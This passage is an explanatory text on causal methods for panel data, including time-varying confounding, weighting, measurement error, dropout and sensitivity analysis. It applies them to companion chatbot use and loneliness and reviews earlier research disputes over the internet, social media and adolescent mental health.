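The RI-CLPM, fixed-effects analysis and experience sampling all compare people with themselves, which removes stable differences such as temperament. In *These are not the effects you are looking for*, Rohrer and Murayama (2023) argue that such comparisons are neither necessary nor sufficient for causal conclusions, although they can help a great deal.

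### Neither necessary nor sufficient

A study can estimate an average effect without comparing anyone with themselves. Suppose researchers choose 500 of 1,000 people by lottery to use a companion chatbot for a month, keep the other 500 from using it, and measure everyone's loneliness once, at the end. The average of the 1,000 individual effects equals the average loneliness if everybody used the chatbot minus the average if nobody did. Because of the lottery, the two groups differ only by chance at the start, so each can stand in for all 1,000 people. The difference between their average loneliness at the end therefore estimates the average effect, but it doesn't show whom the chatbot helped or harmed.

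Rohrer and Murayama use the question of whether talking more makes people happier to show why within-person data aren't sufficient. Comparing a woman's talkative days with her quiet days removes the influence of her extraversion. But she may have been talkative on Saturday because she was at a party, and the party might have cheered her up even if she had hardly spoken. Parties are a time-varying confounder, and the comparison is sound only if researchers have adjusted for every such confounder.

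For chatbots, a breakup could play the same role as the party. Suppose that in any wave one person in ten has a breakup, which raises both their chatbot use and their loneliness by 1 unit in that wave. Everything else that varies is independent noise with variance 1, and chatbot use has no effect on loneliness. An event with a probability of 0.1 has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The breakups therefore give use and loneliness a covariance of 0.09 and raise the variance of use to 1.09, so the within-person slope is

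0.09 / 1.09 ≈ 0.08.

Subtracting each person's average doesn't remove the false effect, because the breakup isn't part of anyone's usual level. Adding waves doesn't remove it either. With 500 people and four waves, the standard error is about 0.026, so the false effect is more than three standard errors from zero.

Orth and colleagues found that half of published RI-CLPM effects were 0.05 or smaller and three quarters were 0.11 or smaller. An event that affects a tenth of participants can thus produce a slope of 0.08, which is larger than the typical published effect. The comparison is rough because this slope is within one wave and the published effects are from one wave to the next.

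Using the previous wave's chatbot use as the predictor solves the problem only if the breakup has no separate influence on later loneliness. If people are still lonely in March only because loneliness fades slowly, controlling for January's loneliness is enough. But a breakup might add 1 unit of loneliness in its own wave and another in the next, when the former partner's friends stop calling. A regression of loneliness on the previous wave's use and loneliness would then give a false effect of 0.08 again. Rohrer and Murayama make the same point about parties, which make people talkative at once but may also lift their mood for days.

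Researchers can ask about breakups and control for them, which brings the slope in the example to zero. But if participants report only half of their breakups, the slope is still about 0.045. The twelve-month chatbot study that Hedrih describes included questions about breakups, moves, new relationships and becoming a parent. Breakups were followed by lower social connection four months later but not by more chatbot use, which is evidence that they were not an important confounder over that interval. People might still use chatbots more in the first few weeks after a breakup. A list of major events will also miss smaller ones, such as a friend no longer replying to messages.

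Slow changes can also make loneliness and chatbot use rise together when neither causes the other. If people in failing health become a little lonelier and use chatbots a little more every month, subtracting each person's averages leaves both trends in the data.

### When a confounder is also a result of chatbot use

Contact with friends is harder to control for than breakups, even if researchers measure it perfectly. People who see less of their friends may be lonelier and more likely to turn to chatbots, so contact is a confounder. But earlier chatbot use may be the reason they see less of their friends, and then holding contact constant removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. *Making fair comparisons in pregnancy medication safety studies* describes the same "double bind" for antidepressants. Depression influences whether a woman takes them later in pregnancy, but her depression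 also depends on whether she took them earlier.

A hypothetical panel of 800 people illustrates the problem. At wave 1, half of them use a chatbot, for reasons unrelated to loneliness. Afterwards, 240 of the 400 users see less of their friends, compared with 80 of the 400 non-users, and chatbot use causes the entire difference. At wave 2, three quarters of the people who see less of their friends use a chatbot, compared with one quarter of the others. Seeing less of friends raises loneliness by 2 points, and using a chatbot at wave 2 lowers it by half a point.

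The true effect of using a chatbot at both waves, rather than at neither, is +0.3 points. Use at wave 1 raises the share of people with reduced contact from 20% to 60%, which adds 0.8 points on average (0.4 × 2). Use at wave 2 subtracts 0.5 points.

Without any controls, people who used a chatbot at both waves average 5.14 on loneliness, and people who used it at neither average 4.15. The difference of 0.98 overstates the effect of chatbot use, because people who had lost contact with others were more likely to choose a chatbot at wave 2. If researchers hold contact constant, the difference becomes −0.5, and chatbots appear to reduce loneliness. This comparison leaves out the contact people lost through earlier chatbot use.

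#### Weighting instead of controlling

Marginal structural models, which the epidemiologist James Robins and colleagues developed, avoid this problem by weighting some people more heavily than others. They describe how lonely people would be on average under different histories of use, such as using a chatbot at every wave or at none. Mulder (2024), in *Structural Equation Modeling for Description, Prediction, and Causation*, divides the estimation into three steps.

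First, researchers estimate how likely each person was to use a chatbot as much as they did at each wave, given their earlier use and the recorded confounders. In the example, the probability of using a chatbot at wave 2 was 0.75 for someone with reduced contact and 0.25 for someone with unchanged contact.

Second, they weight each person by dividing 1 by each probability and multiplying the results across waves. People who did something unusual for their circumstances count for more. At wave 1 everyone in the example had the same chance of using a chatbot, so only wave 2 matters.

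| Chatbot use | Contact with friends | People | Loneliness | Weight | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both waves | Reduced | 180 | 5.5 | 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 | 240 |
| Both waves | Unchanged | 40 | 3.5 | 1 / 0.25 = 4 | 160 |
| Neither wave | Reduced | 20 | 6 | 1 / 0.25 = 4 | 80 |
| Neither wave | Unchanged | 240 | 4 | 1 / 0.75 = 1.33 | 320 |

Third, they compare loneliness in the weighted data. People who used a chatbot at both waves now average 4.7 and people who used it at neither average 4.4. The difference is 0.3, which is correct.

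The weights work because they remove the effect of contact on later chatbot use and leave the effect of earlier use on contact unchanged. After weighting, the 220 people who used a chatbot at both waves represent all 400 who used one at wave 1, 240 of whom had lost contact with friends.

Researchers usually stabilize the weights by replacing the 1 in the numerator with the probability of a person's use given only their earlier use. For the two groups who used a chatbot at both waves, this changes the weights from 1.33 and 4 to 0.73 and 2.2. The estimate stays the same, but no single participant counts for as much. If researchers measure hours of use instead of whether a person used a chatbot, they replace the probabilities with probability densities.

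Researchers have applied these models to similar questions about young people. School absence and mental health problems may each lead to the other, so *The impact of school absence on mental health* multiplied weights across waves to study both in English children at ages 7, 11 and 14.

#### What the weights assume

A marginal structural model requires researchers to have recorded every confounder at every wave, without measurement error. An unrecorded breakup biases its estimates, just as it biases those from a fixed-effects analysis.

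Everyone must also have had some chance of using a chatbot and some chance of not using one, whatever their history. If everyone who lost touch with their friends turned to a chatbot, there would be no non-users who had lost touch with theirs to weight more heavily. Very small chances are nearly as bad, because a person with a 2% chance of doing what they did counts as 50 people.

"Using a chatbot less" also needs a precise definition, because the effect on loneliness depends on why use fell. A man might stop because the subscription became too expensive or because he fell in love, and the two reasons would probably have different consequences for his loneliness. Rohrer and Murayama illustrate the problem with obesity. Dieting, exercise and amputation all reduce weight, but they have different effects on how long a person lives.

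Finally, the model that predicts chatbot use must be correct. Mulder used both weighting and a conventional path analysis to estimate how giving up smoking for two years affects body weight among 2,736 Dutch smokers. The weighted estimate was a loss of 1.87 kg (95% confidence interval from a loss of 4.29 to a gain of 0.53), and the path analysis estimate was a gain of 0.69 kg (from a loss of 0.01 to a gain of 1.34). The two analyses adjusted for different confounders and made different assumptions, so their results could easily differ. Mulder warns against interpreting either result as causal, partly because the survey didn't record how much people ate.

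#### Removing stable traits as well

An ordinary marginal structural model controls for temperament only if researchers have measured it. *Within-Person Variability Score-Based Causal Inference* (Usami, 2023) therefore combines weighting with the removal of stable traits.

The first step separates each variable into a stable trait and departures from it, as the RI-CLPM does. Usami does this separately for loneliness, use and contact, so that a wrong assumption about how they influence one another can't distort the separation. The method then calculates a score for each person's departure at each wave. Subtracting each person's average instead biased the estimates in Usami's simulations, especially when there were few waves.

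The second step applies a marginal structural model to these scores instead of the original answers. Usami prefers a related technique, the structural nested mean model. It starts with the most recent chatbot use and estimates the effect that, when subtracted from everyone's loneliness, leaves loneliness unrelated to that use among people with the same history. It then repeats this for earlier waves, working backward. The estimates are correct if either the model of chatbot use or the model of loneliness is correct.

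The method needs at least three waves and shares the RI-CLPM's assumptions about stable traits. It also assumes that researchers measured contact before use at each wave, but a questionnaire about the past month would measure both over the same period.

Usami tried the method on 416 teenagers in Tokyo who had reported raised depressive symptoms. Sleeping an hour longer than usual at age 12 reduced symptoms at age 14 by an estimated 2.7 points on a 26-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 4.9). Subtracting averages instead gave an increase of 0.1 points, and leaving the stable traits in gave a reduction of 1.5 points, but neither estimate was statistically significant. Only 113 of the teenagers answered at all three ages, so the example is better evidence that the choice of method matters than that sleep prevents depression.

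### Measurement error

Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between them but keeps the random errors in their answers. In the Finnish study of problematic internet use, removing those differences left only 21.1% of the variation in use. If random error accounted for 10% of all the variation, which would be quite good for a questionnaire, it would make up nearly half of that 21.1%. Random error would then shrink an estimate from a one-time survey by a tenth and the within-person estimate by nearly half.

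If heavy chatbot users are much lonelier than light users, but people are only slightly lonelier when they use chatbots more than usual, part of the difference may come from poor measurement, so it isn't necessarily evidence that stable traits explain the larger association.

Error in measuring earlier loneliness can make chatbot use appear to affect later loneliness when it doesn't. Suppose researchers survey people in January and March. In each survey, people's true departures from their usual chatbot use and loneliness correlate at 0.4, and half of any departure in loneliness carries over to the next survey. Use has no effect on loneliness. With perfect measures, a regression that controls for January loneliness correctly estimates zero. If half of the measured variation in loneliness is error, the same regression estimates an effect of about 0.08 standard deviations. The January score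 misses some of the loneliness people felt, and their chatbot use is correlated with the part it misses, so use still predicts March loneliness after controlling for that score.

Orth and colleagues also mention that measuring both variables by the same method can inflate cross-lagged effects. For instance, people in a bad mood may give gloomier answers to every question.

More elaborate models don't solve the problem of measurement error by themselves. When Usami added errors to the simulated measurements, the bias increased for every method tested. Researchers can separate some of the error from real change by asking several questions about loneliness at each wave and modeling what the answers have in common. For chatbot use, logs avoid the errors that memory and mood introduce into self-reports.

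### When participants leave

In most panels, some people stop answering. In the study that Hedrih describes, only 979 of 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. If people leave because of stable traits, such as a dislike of questionnaires, within-person estimates can still be correct for the people who stay. But the estimates can be biased if changes in loneliness or chatbot use affect who leaves.

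Suppose chatbot use has no effect on loneliness and 400 people are due to answer the final survey. Half are using chatbots more than usual, and half of each group are lonelier than usual.

| | Due to answer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual use, not lonelier | 100 | 100 |
| Usual use, lonelier | 100 | 80 |
| Heavier use, not lonelier | 100 | 80 |
| Heavier use, lonelier | 100 | 40 |

Among those who answer, 33% of the heavier users are lonelier than usual (40 of 120), compared with 44% of the others (80 of 180). Chatbots seem to protect people because so many of the lonelier heavy users have dropped out. If 64 of these users had answered instead of 40, the share would have been 44% in both groups. The bias arises here because people who are both lonelier and heavier users leave more often than the separate effects of loneliness and heavy use would produce. Those separate effects alone need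 not cause bias. The bias can also go the other way. If people lose interest in a study about loneliness because a chatbot has helped them, chatbots will look harmful.

Full-information maximum likelihood uses all the answers people gave before they left, instead of discarding everyone with a missing wave. It assumes that answers are missing at random, meaning that the missing answers are unrelated to who left once the model accounts for the recorded answers. This holds if people leave in June because of loneliness they reported in March, but not if they leave because they became lonely in June. The model for the variables must also be correct, and it usually assumes normal distributions.

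Inverse-probability weights give more weight to participants who resemble those who left. If half of the people who were lonely heavy users in March return in June, each one who returns counts double. *Social contact and inequalities in depressive symptoms and loneliness among older adults* used weights for dropout in an English panel. The weights are correct only if recorded answers explain the dropout and every kind of participant had some chance of staying. Researchers could not calculate the right weights for the table above, because they wouldn't know which of the missing people had become lonelier.

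The Heckman correction, named after the economist James Heckman, allows unrecorded loneliness to affect who stays. One equation predicts whether each person stays. The equation for loneliness then includes an extra term,

ρ·σ·φ(z) / Φ(z),

where z is the person's predicted tendency to stay, and φ and Φ are the height of the standard normal curve at z and the area below it. The standard deviation of the unexplained part of loneliness is σ, and ρ is its correlation with the unexplained part of staying.

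Suppose σ is 1.5 points and ρ is −0.3, so lonelier people are less likely to stay than the first equation predicts. Among people with a 50% predicted chance of staying, those who stay are on average 0.36 points less lonely than the whole group. Among people with a 90% chance, the difference is 0.09 points. The correction uses this pattern to estimate what the missing people would have reported.

This method relies on a strong assumption that the unexplained parts of the two equations follow a joint normal distribution. To avoid relying on this assumption alone, researchers need something that affects whether people stay in the study but is unrelated to their loneliness, such as a larger payment for the final survey offered to randomly chosen participants. Few panels are likely to include such an experiment unless someone planned it from the start.

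Researchers can't tell from the data which assumption about the missing answers is correct. Usami recommends sensitivity analyses when they suspect that answers aren't missing at random. For example, they could assume that people who dropped out were half a point lonelier than the model predicts, then a full point, and see when the conclusion changes.

### Looking for hidden bias

Sensitivity analysis can also show how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. In the breakup example, suppose a breakup raises use by a units and loneliness by b units. The false slope is then

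0.09·a·b / (1 + 0.09·a²).

Breakups alone would produce a slope of 0.02 if they raised use and loneliness by half a unit each, 0.08 if they raised both by 1 unit and 0.26 if they raised both by 2 units. If breakups plausibly raise each by no more than 1 unit, a researcher could dismiss them as the whole explanation for a slope of 0.2, but not for a slope of 0.05.

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced, doesn't require researchers to specify how common the confounder is. It applies to risk ratios. Suppose people who use chatbots more than usual are 1.3 times as likely to become lonely. The E-value is

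1.3 + √(1.3 × 0.3) ≈ 1.92.

To explain the whole association, a hidden confounder would need to be linked to both chatbot use and loneliness by risk ratios of at least 1.92 each (the E-value), beyond everything the researchers had adjusted for. One link could be weaker if the other were stronger. If the confidence interval began at 1.05, ratios of 1.28 would be enough to shift the interval to include no effect. Researchers still have to judge whether such a confounder is likely, and it helps to compare the E-value with the influence of the confounders they measured.

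*Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to exposures and confounders that change over time, which lets researchers check whether some stages of a study are more vulnerable to unmeasured confounding than others. *Sensitivity Analysis for Marginal Structural Models* (2022) includes a method for cases where hidden confounding affects only a fraction of people, such as when some participants go through a breakup.

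Negative controls test for bias by looking for a link where no causal effect is possible. Chatbot use can't cause colds, so if people report more colds in months when they use chatbots more, something else must be responsible, such as spending more time at home in winter or complaining more in a bad mood. Researchers can also replace the supposed cause, for example by testing whether people are lonelier when they check the weather forecast more often. Using chatbots for practical tasks would be a poor replacement, because it may itself affect loneliness. A negative control reveals only the biases it shares with the main comparison. Finding no link with colds wouldn't rule out bias from breakups, which could increase both loneliness and chatbot use without affecting how many colds people report.

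Researchers can also test whether future chatbot use predicts present loneliness. June's use can't have caused March's loneliness, so if it predicts that loneliness with March's use held constant, the analysis has a problem. Loneliness in March may have led people to use chatbots later, which violates strict exogeneity, or a lasting confounder may have affected both. The test can't distinguish between these explanations. Rohrer and Murayama mention an approach by the sociologists Felix Elwert and Fabian Pfeffer that uses future values to reduce hidden bias as well as detect it.

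Passing this test is only weak evidence against confounders that come and go. In the original breakup example, a breakup affects use and loneliness only in the wave in which it happens, so use in the next wave is unrelated to present loneliness. The analysis therefore passes the test even though the estimated effect of 0.08 is due entirely to confounding.

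## What the disputes over the internet and social media showed

Before people worried about chatbots, researchers disagreed about whether the internet made people lonely, and later about whether social media made teenagers depressed. Studies with better methods often found smaller effects, but they didn't settle the disagreement.

### The internet paradox

Robert Kraut and colleagues followed 169 people in 73 Pittsburgh households during their first one to two years online (*Internet paradox*, 1998). The researchers gave families a computer and an internet connection in 1995 or 1996, logged their use automatically, and surveyed them before they started and again in 1997. People who used the internet more became lonelier and more depressed, talked less with their families and kept up with fewer people. The researchers called this a paradox because participants used the internet mainly to communicate,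 which usually does people good.

The logs avoided the errors of self-reported use, and the first survey recorded how lonely people were before the study put them online. But the analysis controlled only for that earlier loneliness so, as with the CLPM, people's return to their usual level of loneliness could look like an effect of the internet. The families were also unusual, because they had strong social ties at the start and few of their friends and relatives were online.

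In *Internet Paradox Revisited*, Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues (2001) followed 208 of the participants for up to three years and found that most of the harm had faded. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) gives the results by period. In the first 12 to 18 months, heavier use was associated with rising loneliness and depressive symptoms. After that, it was associated with falling depressive symptoms but not with changes in loneliness. Only stress increased with use throughout.

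The participants may have learned to use the internet in ways that suited them, or the internet may have become better for them. Between 1995 and 1998, the number of Americans with internet access at home more than quadrupled, so many more of the participants' friends could answer their emails. Kiesler and colleagues acknowledge that following the same people can't separate these explanations. Bias from stable traits is a less convincing explanation, because it should have affected both periods.

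The group also surveyed more than 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, three times between February 1998 and February 1999. In this sample, people who used the internet more gained larger local social circles (a standardized coefficient of 0.12), saw more of friends and family face to face (0.09) and were in a better mood (0.14). Extraverts who used the internet more became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier.

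Kraut and colleagues call this pattern "rich get richer". The opposite theory, social compensation, predicts that shy or poorly supported people gain most because they find online what they lack elsewhere. The same disagreement has returned with companion chatbots. But the evidence for "rich get richer" was modest. The analysis related internet use to outcomes in the same period, so people could have both used the internet more and fared better because they were more sociable in those months. Use was also self-reported this time, and the self-reports correlated only 0.55 and 0.42 with logged sessions among the people who had logs.

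#### An experiment that adoption overtook

Kiesler and colleagues had planned the second study as a randomized experiment. They offered free internet service to half of the households that had bought a computer and paid the other half $225 instead. Six months later, 94% of the first group had internet access, but so did 84% of the second.

A difference in access of 10 percentage points is too small to be useful. If internet access made people lonelier, the average difference in loneliness between the two groups would be a tenth of the effect on each person whose access depended on the offer. Detecting it would take about 100 times as many households as a trial in which everyone in one group had access and nobody in the other did. The researchers dropped the comparison, merged the groups and analysed the data as an ordinary panel.

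### Panels of social media users

By the late 2010s, the dispute had moved to teenagers and social media. Psychologist Jean Twenge and colleagues reported in 2018 that social media use, depressive symptoms and suicide had all increased among American adolescents between 2010 and 2015, especially among girls. They concluded that screens might be driving the rise in poor mental health. But they used surveys of different teenagers each year, so they couldn't show whether a given teenager's depression came before or after heavy use. They also couldn't distinguish heavy from moderate users, because the highest option was "almost every day" and more than 85% of the girls surveyed in 2015 chose it.

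Heffer, Good and colleagues (2019) replied to Twenge in *The Longitudinal Association Between Social-Media Use and Depressive Symptoms Among Adolescents*, using two Canadian panels. One surveyed 597 pupils aged about 12 twice, a year apart, and the other surveyed 1,132 university students once a year for six years. The researchers fitted a cross-lagged panel model (CLPM) and analysed males and females separately.

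Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019), in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*, fitted RI-CLPMs to eight yearly waves of a British household survey. 12,672 young people aged 10 to 15 took part, but half of the analyses included fewer than 1,700 of them. The researchers ran 2,268 versions of the analysis, varying the control variables, the treatment of missing answers, the aspect of life satisfaction and other choices. This approach, called specification curve analysis, makes it harder to report only the version with a striking result.

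Coyne, Rogers and colleagues (2020) questioned 500 adolescents once a year from age 13 to 20 for *Does time spent using social media impact mental health?*. Average use rose from 31–60 minutes a day at 13 to more than two hours in young adulthood, according to Medical Xpress' *Does time spent on social media impact mental health?* (2019). When participants used social media more than usual for them, their depression and anxiety did not change a year later. The results were no stronger for girls than for boys.

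*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,876 American children from age 9 or 10 through four yearly waves. It used an RI-CLPM and adjusted for family income, family conflict, childhood adversity and other background factors. The children reported their own social media use, but caregivers reported the children's depressive symptoms.

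The table gives standardized cross-lagged coefficients over one year. Negative coefficients are unfavourable for life satisfaction, and positive ones are unfavourable for depression. Asterisks mark statistically significant coefficients.

| Study and group | Model | From use to later outcome | From outcome to later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heffer and colleagues, girls aged about 12 | CLPM | −0.04 | 0.13* |
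| The same, boys | CLPM | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same, female students | CLPM | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| The same, male students | CLPM | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Orben and colleagues, life satisfaction, median of all versions | RI-CLPM | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Nagata and colleagues, first wave to second | RI-CLPM | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| The same, second to third | RI-CLPM | 0.07* | 0.00 |
| The same, third to fourth | RI-CLPM | 0.09* | 0.00 |

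#### "Trivial" and "medium" effects

Orben and colleagues call their median effects trivial, while Nagata and colleagues call theirs medium. Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of benchmark. Nagata's group used the benchmarks of Orth, Meier and colleagues, in which 0.03 is small and 0.07 is medium. By that standard, Orben's British median of −0.05 falls between small and medium. In the models Orben's group preferred, the significant estimates for girls ranged from −0.09 to −0.04, about the same size as Nagata's.

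The actual differences are small in both studies. In Nagata's data, 0.09 standard deviations is at most about 0.2 points on the caregivers' scale. The average score rose from 1.3 to 1.7 over the whole study.

In the British data, separating people's usual levels of social media use and life satisfaction from their departures from those levels made a clear difference. Across people, the median correlation between the two was −0.13, more than twice the size of the within-person path. Random error in the one-item questions about use probably weakened the within-person path more than the correlation across people, so stable traits may account for less of the gap than it seems.

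Orben and colleagues found hints of influence in both directions among girls. In their preferred models, girls who used social media more than usual were slightly less satisfied with most parts of their lives a year later, and girls who were less satisfied than usual later used social media slightly more. But the confidence intervals for girls and boys overlapped, so the study doesn't establish that girls were more affected. More than half of the estimates from the preferred models were not statistically significant.

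#### Objections to the individual panels

Heffer's younger sample had only two waves, too few for random intercepts. The study became known for finding that depression predicted later social media use among girls but not boys. Yet the girls' estimate of 0.13 and the boys' of 0.09 differ by less than half a standard error, so the data don't support a sex difference in selection. The boys' estimate from use to depression was larger than either (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.29, p = 0.051), so it shouldn't be treated as evidence of no effect. The results for students are more informative, because both intervals from use to depression lie between −0.03 and 0.06.

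With only 500 participants, Coyne's study could easily have missed a small effect. A standardized estimate for a single year would have a standard error of at least about 0.04, so a true effect of 0.05 would usually not reach statistical significance unless the model pooled several years.

Nagata's panel is far larger, but its order of events is less certain than it seems. Suppose a girl becomes unhappy at 11 and starts spending her evenings on social media, but her mother doesn't notice the unhappiness until the girl is 12. The data would show social media use first and depression a year later, even if the unhappiness had led to the use. Caregivers' delay in noticing symptoms could also explain why symptoms never predicted later use.

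The children had also barely started using social media. Their average use rose from 7 minutes a day at the first wave to 73 minutes at the fourth, so a fixed "usual level" hardly describes them. Puberty is an obvious time-varying confounder, since children who reach it early may join social media sooner and become depressed sooner for other reasons. The path from use to depression grew stronger as the children got older and used social media more. We would expect this if social media did harm, but also if puberty explained the link.

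### The dispute over direction

Social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that social media is a major cause of the rise in teenage depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, and Twenge largely agrees. Developmental psychologist Candice Odgers replied in *Nature* in March 2024 that where studies find links over time, they suggest that young people with mental-health problems use social media more or differently, which would be selection rather than an effect of social media.

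*Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, published in Haidt's newsletter After Babel, examines three sources that Odgers cited, including Heffer's study and a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues of 226 studies, 24 of them longitudinal. The meta-analysis found no significant link over time between social media use and psychological distress in either direction, with estimates of −0.04 from use to distress and 0.00 from distress to use. This result supports neither selection, in which distress leads to use, nor Haidt's view that use leads to distress.

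*Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* (Puukko, Hietajärvi and colleagues, 2020) followed 2,891 Finnish adolescents over five waves. Depressive symptoms predicted small increases in active social media use within the same person, but active use didn't predict depressive symptoms. After Babel objects that the study measured chatting, posting and following friends rather than hours of use, which it compares to testing whether sugar is unhealthy by asking people how much fruit they eat. The objection limits what the study can show about total time, but the finding still shows selection into the more social uses, which are the closest parallel to talking with a chatbot for company.

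On the other side, After Babel cites a study of 6,595 American adolescents by Riehm and colleagues. Those who used social media for more than three hours a day were 1.6 times as likely as non-users to have later internalizing problems, such as anxiety and depression (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.31). The study measured mental health at the first wave, social media use at the second and the outcome at the third, to reduce the risk of reverse causation. But a teenager who became depressed between the first two waves could have used social media more at the second as a result, and still been depressed at the third. The E-value is about 2.6 for the estimate and 1.5 for the lower end of the interval, so a moderately strong confounder could make the result compatible with no effect.

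After Babel also lists a 2025 study by Grund and Luciana among those in which earlier use predicted later depression. As the post describes it, the study tested only whether children's early characteristics predicted their later screen use, and found that anxiety and depression did not. This is evidence against selection in that sample, but the study did not estimate harm from screen use.

Some arguments for selection make the same mistake in reverse. *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?*, a review that argues for reverse causation, begins its longitudinal evidence with studies in which social media use did not predict depression. Those results are evidence against social media use leading to depression, but they don't show that depression leads to social media use.

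*Examination of the temporal sequence between social media use and well-being* reports that, in a panel of adults, an extra hour of daily use predicted 0.002 points less life satisfaction a year later, while an extra point of life satisfaction predicted 0.127 hours (about 7.6 minutes) less use. It describes the second association as significantly stronger. But the first number is in points per hour and the second is in hours per point, so 0.127 being larger than 0.002 does not show which influence is stronger.

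### The dispute over size and outcome

Researchers now mostly agree that heavier social media users report worse mental health, according to *Social Media and Mental Health*, a running review by Haidt, Rausch and Twenge that is open to comments from their critics. Some researchers put the correlation at around 0.04 and consider it unimportant. Others put it between 0.10 and 0.20, which is comparable to many recognized threats to public health.

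One exchange in the review concerns a survey of 120,115 English adolescents. Andrew Przybylski, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that screen use beyond a moderate amount explained 1% or less of the variation in well-being. This link was also less than a third as strong as the link between well-being and eating breakfast regularly. Twenge replied that in the same data, twice as many heavy smartphone users as light users had low well-being.

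Both statements can be true. If use and unhappiness are normally distributed and correlate at 0.10, use explains 1% of the variation in unhappiness. Low well-being, defined as being in the unhappiest tenth of adolescents, would then affect 13.9% of those whose use is two standard deviations above average and 6.8% of those two standard deviations below. The risk is about twice as high for the heavier users, but few adolescents are in either group.

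However, neither number measures harm, because both come from comparing different people at one time. The comparison with breakfast has the same problem, since unhappiness may lead teenagers to skip breakfast.

Haidt and colleagues add that poor measurement makes real links look weak. This is true of random errors, but not of errors that depend on mood, such as when unhappy teenagers overestimate their hours online.

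The two camps also disagree about which outcome matters. After Babel treats studies of life satisfaction as less useful, because Haidt's claim concerns depression and anxiety. Orben and colleagues worry more that researchers can try many outcomes and analyses until one gives a significant result. A study can address both concerns by naming its main outcome in advance.

These panels provide little evidence about loneliness. The early internet studies measured it, but Heffer, Coyne, Nagata and Puukko measured depression, Coyne also measured anxiety, and Orben's group measured life satisfaction. Hancock's longitudinal analysis combined loneliness with depression and anxiety. A technology could make people more or less lonely without changing how depressed they are.

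### Effects on people who don't use it

Haidt and colleagues argue that nearly all of this research could miss the most important harm, because social media could harm even pupils who never use it. If most pupils at a school join Instagram, the others' friends may stop meeting after class, or gossip may become crueller.

Suppose everyone at a school of 100 pupils scores 4 on a loneliness scale. Then 80 of them join a new app. Pupils now meet less often, which makes everyone 0.8 points lonelier. The 80 who joined recover 0.2 of those points because they can take part in the conversations on the app.

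| | Before the app | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 pupils who join | 4.0 | 4.6 | +0.6 |
| 20 pupils who don't | 4.0 | 4.8 | +0.8 |
| Whole school | 4.0 | 4.64 | +0.64 |

A survey taken after the app arrives would find users less lonely than non-users. A fixed-effects analysis with wave effects would estimate that joining reduces loneliness by 0.2 points, because the wave effects absorb the 0.8-point rise in loneliness that all pupils share. If researchers persuaded one pupil to quit, that pupil would become lonelier. Each result would be correct for a single pupil, but none would show that the app had made the whole school lonelier.

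This argument explains why small individual effects don't rule out a large effect on a generation, but it doesn't show that such an effect exists. Haidt and colleagues note that depression also rose among young people who weren't on social media. That fits their theory, but it also fits any other cause that affected all young people at the time. Testing the theory requires comparing whole schools, colleges or regions that adopted the technology at different times or to different degrees.

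### Experiments with leaving and arriving

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These users spent more time offline with friends and family, and their well-being improved slightly compared with a control group's. Because the groups were assigned at random, neither temperament nor a recent breakup could explain the difference, which no panel study can guarantee.

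A larger study, published in 2026, ran separate experiments on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US presidential election. The treatment groups stayed off the platform for six weeks, and the control groups stayed off for only the first. Those who stayed off longer reported a slightly better emotional state, measured by happiness, depression and anxiety. The comparison measures the effect of the five extra weeks, so it leaves out most of any benefit that people gained in the first few days.

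Both experiments took place during election campaigns, when social media may be unusually upsetting. The second also took place during the pandemic, when it was harder to replace time online with time among friends. Participants knew they had stopped using social media, so those who expected to feel better may have reported feeling better. We also can't learn much from these experiments about adolescents who have used social media since childhood, because a few weeks away may not undo years of use.

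Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) studied what happened when Facebook arrived. The site opened to one college after another from 2004 onwards, so they could compare changes in students' mental health at colleges that already had it with changes at colleges still waiting. This is a difference-in-differences design. If the share of depressed students rose from 20% to 25% at a college that got Facebook, and from 18% to 20% at one that didn't, the estimated effect would be an increase of 3 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

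"Social Media and Mental Health" found that Facebook's arrival at colleges made students' mental health worse. Because the study compared whole colleges, its estimate includes effects on students who never joined. In the school example, comparing whole schools would show the 0.64-point increase in loneliness, while a deactivation experiment would show that leaving makes a pupil 0.2 points lonelier. In the real studies, people felt slightly better after leaving Facebook and slightly worse after it reached their college, so the results didn't conflict in this way.

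The college study has a different weakness because it assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed equally at colleges that got it early and late. Facebook began at Harvard and spread first to other selective colleges, where students may have been under growing pressure for other reasons. Data from before Facebook arrived can show whether the colleges had followed similar trends until then, but not whether they would have continued to without it. Facebook in 2004 was also a website for college students, without an endless feed on a phone.

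### What better panels settled

The within-person panels make it unlikely that an ordinary increase in social media use has a large average effect on adolescents' depression or life satisfaction a year later. Even in Nagata's study, which found the clearest evidence of harm, no confidence interval for the path from use to depression went above 0.14. The panels could still miss a large effect that lasted only a few days, affected only a minority or came from years of steady use.

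The direction of the link is less settled. Nagata's group found a path only from use to depression, Puukko's found one only from depression to use, and Orben's found weak paths both ways among girls. An Australian study that Nagata and colleagues cite also used an RI-CLPM and found no link between social media use and depression in either direction. These studies cover different ages, years and kinds of use, so one answer may not hold for all of them, and more participants alone wouldn't resolve the differences.

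Part of the answer may be that hours are the wrong measure. A Dutch RI-CLPM study, also cited by Nagata and colleagues, found that problematic use predicted worse mental health a year later, while intensity of use did not. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* found that early adolescents' depressive symptoms increased more if they reacted strongly to comparisons with people who seemed better off. Time spent on social media did not predict an increase. Problematic use is a difficult predictor, though, because questionnaires often define it partly by distress, which is close to the outcome.

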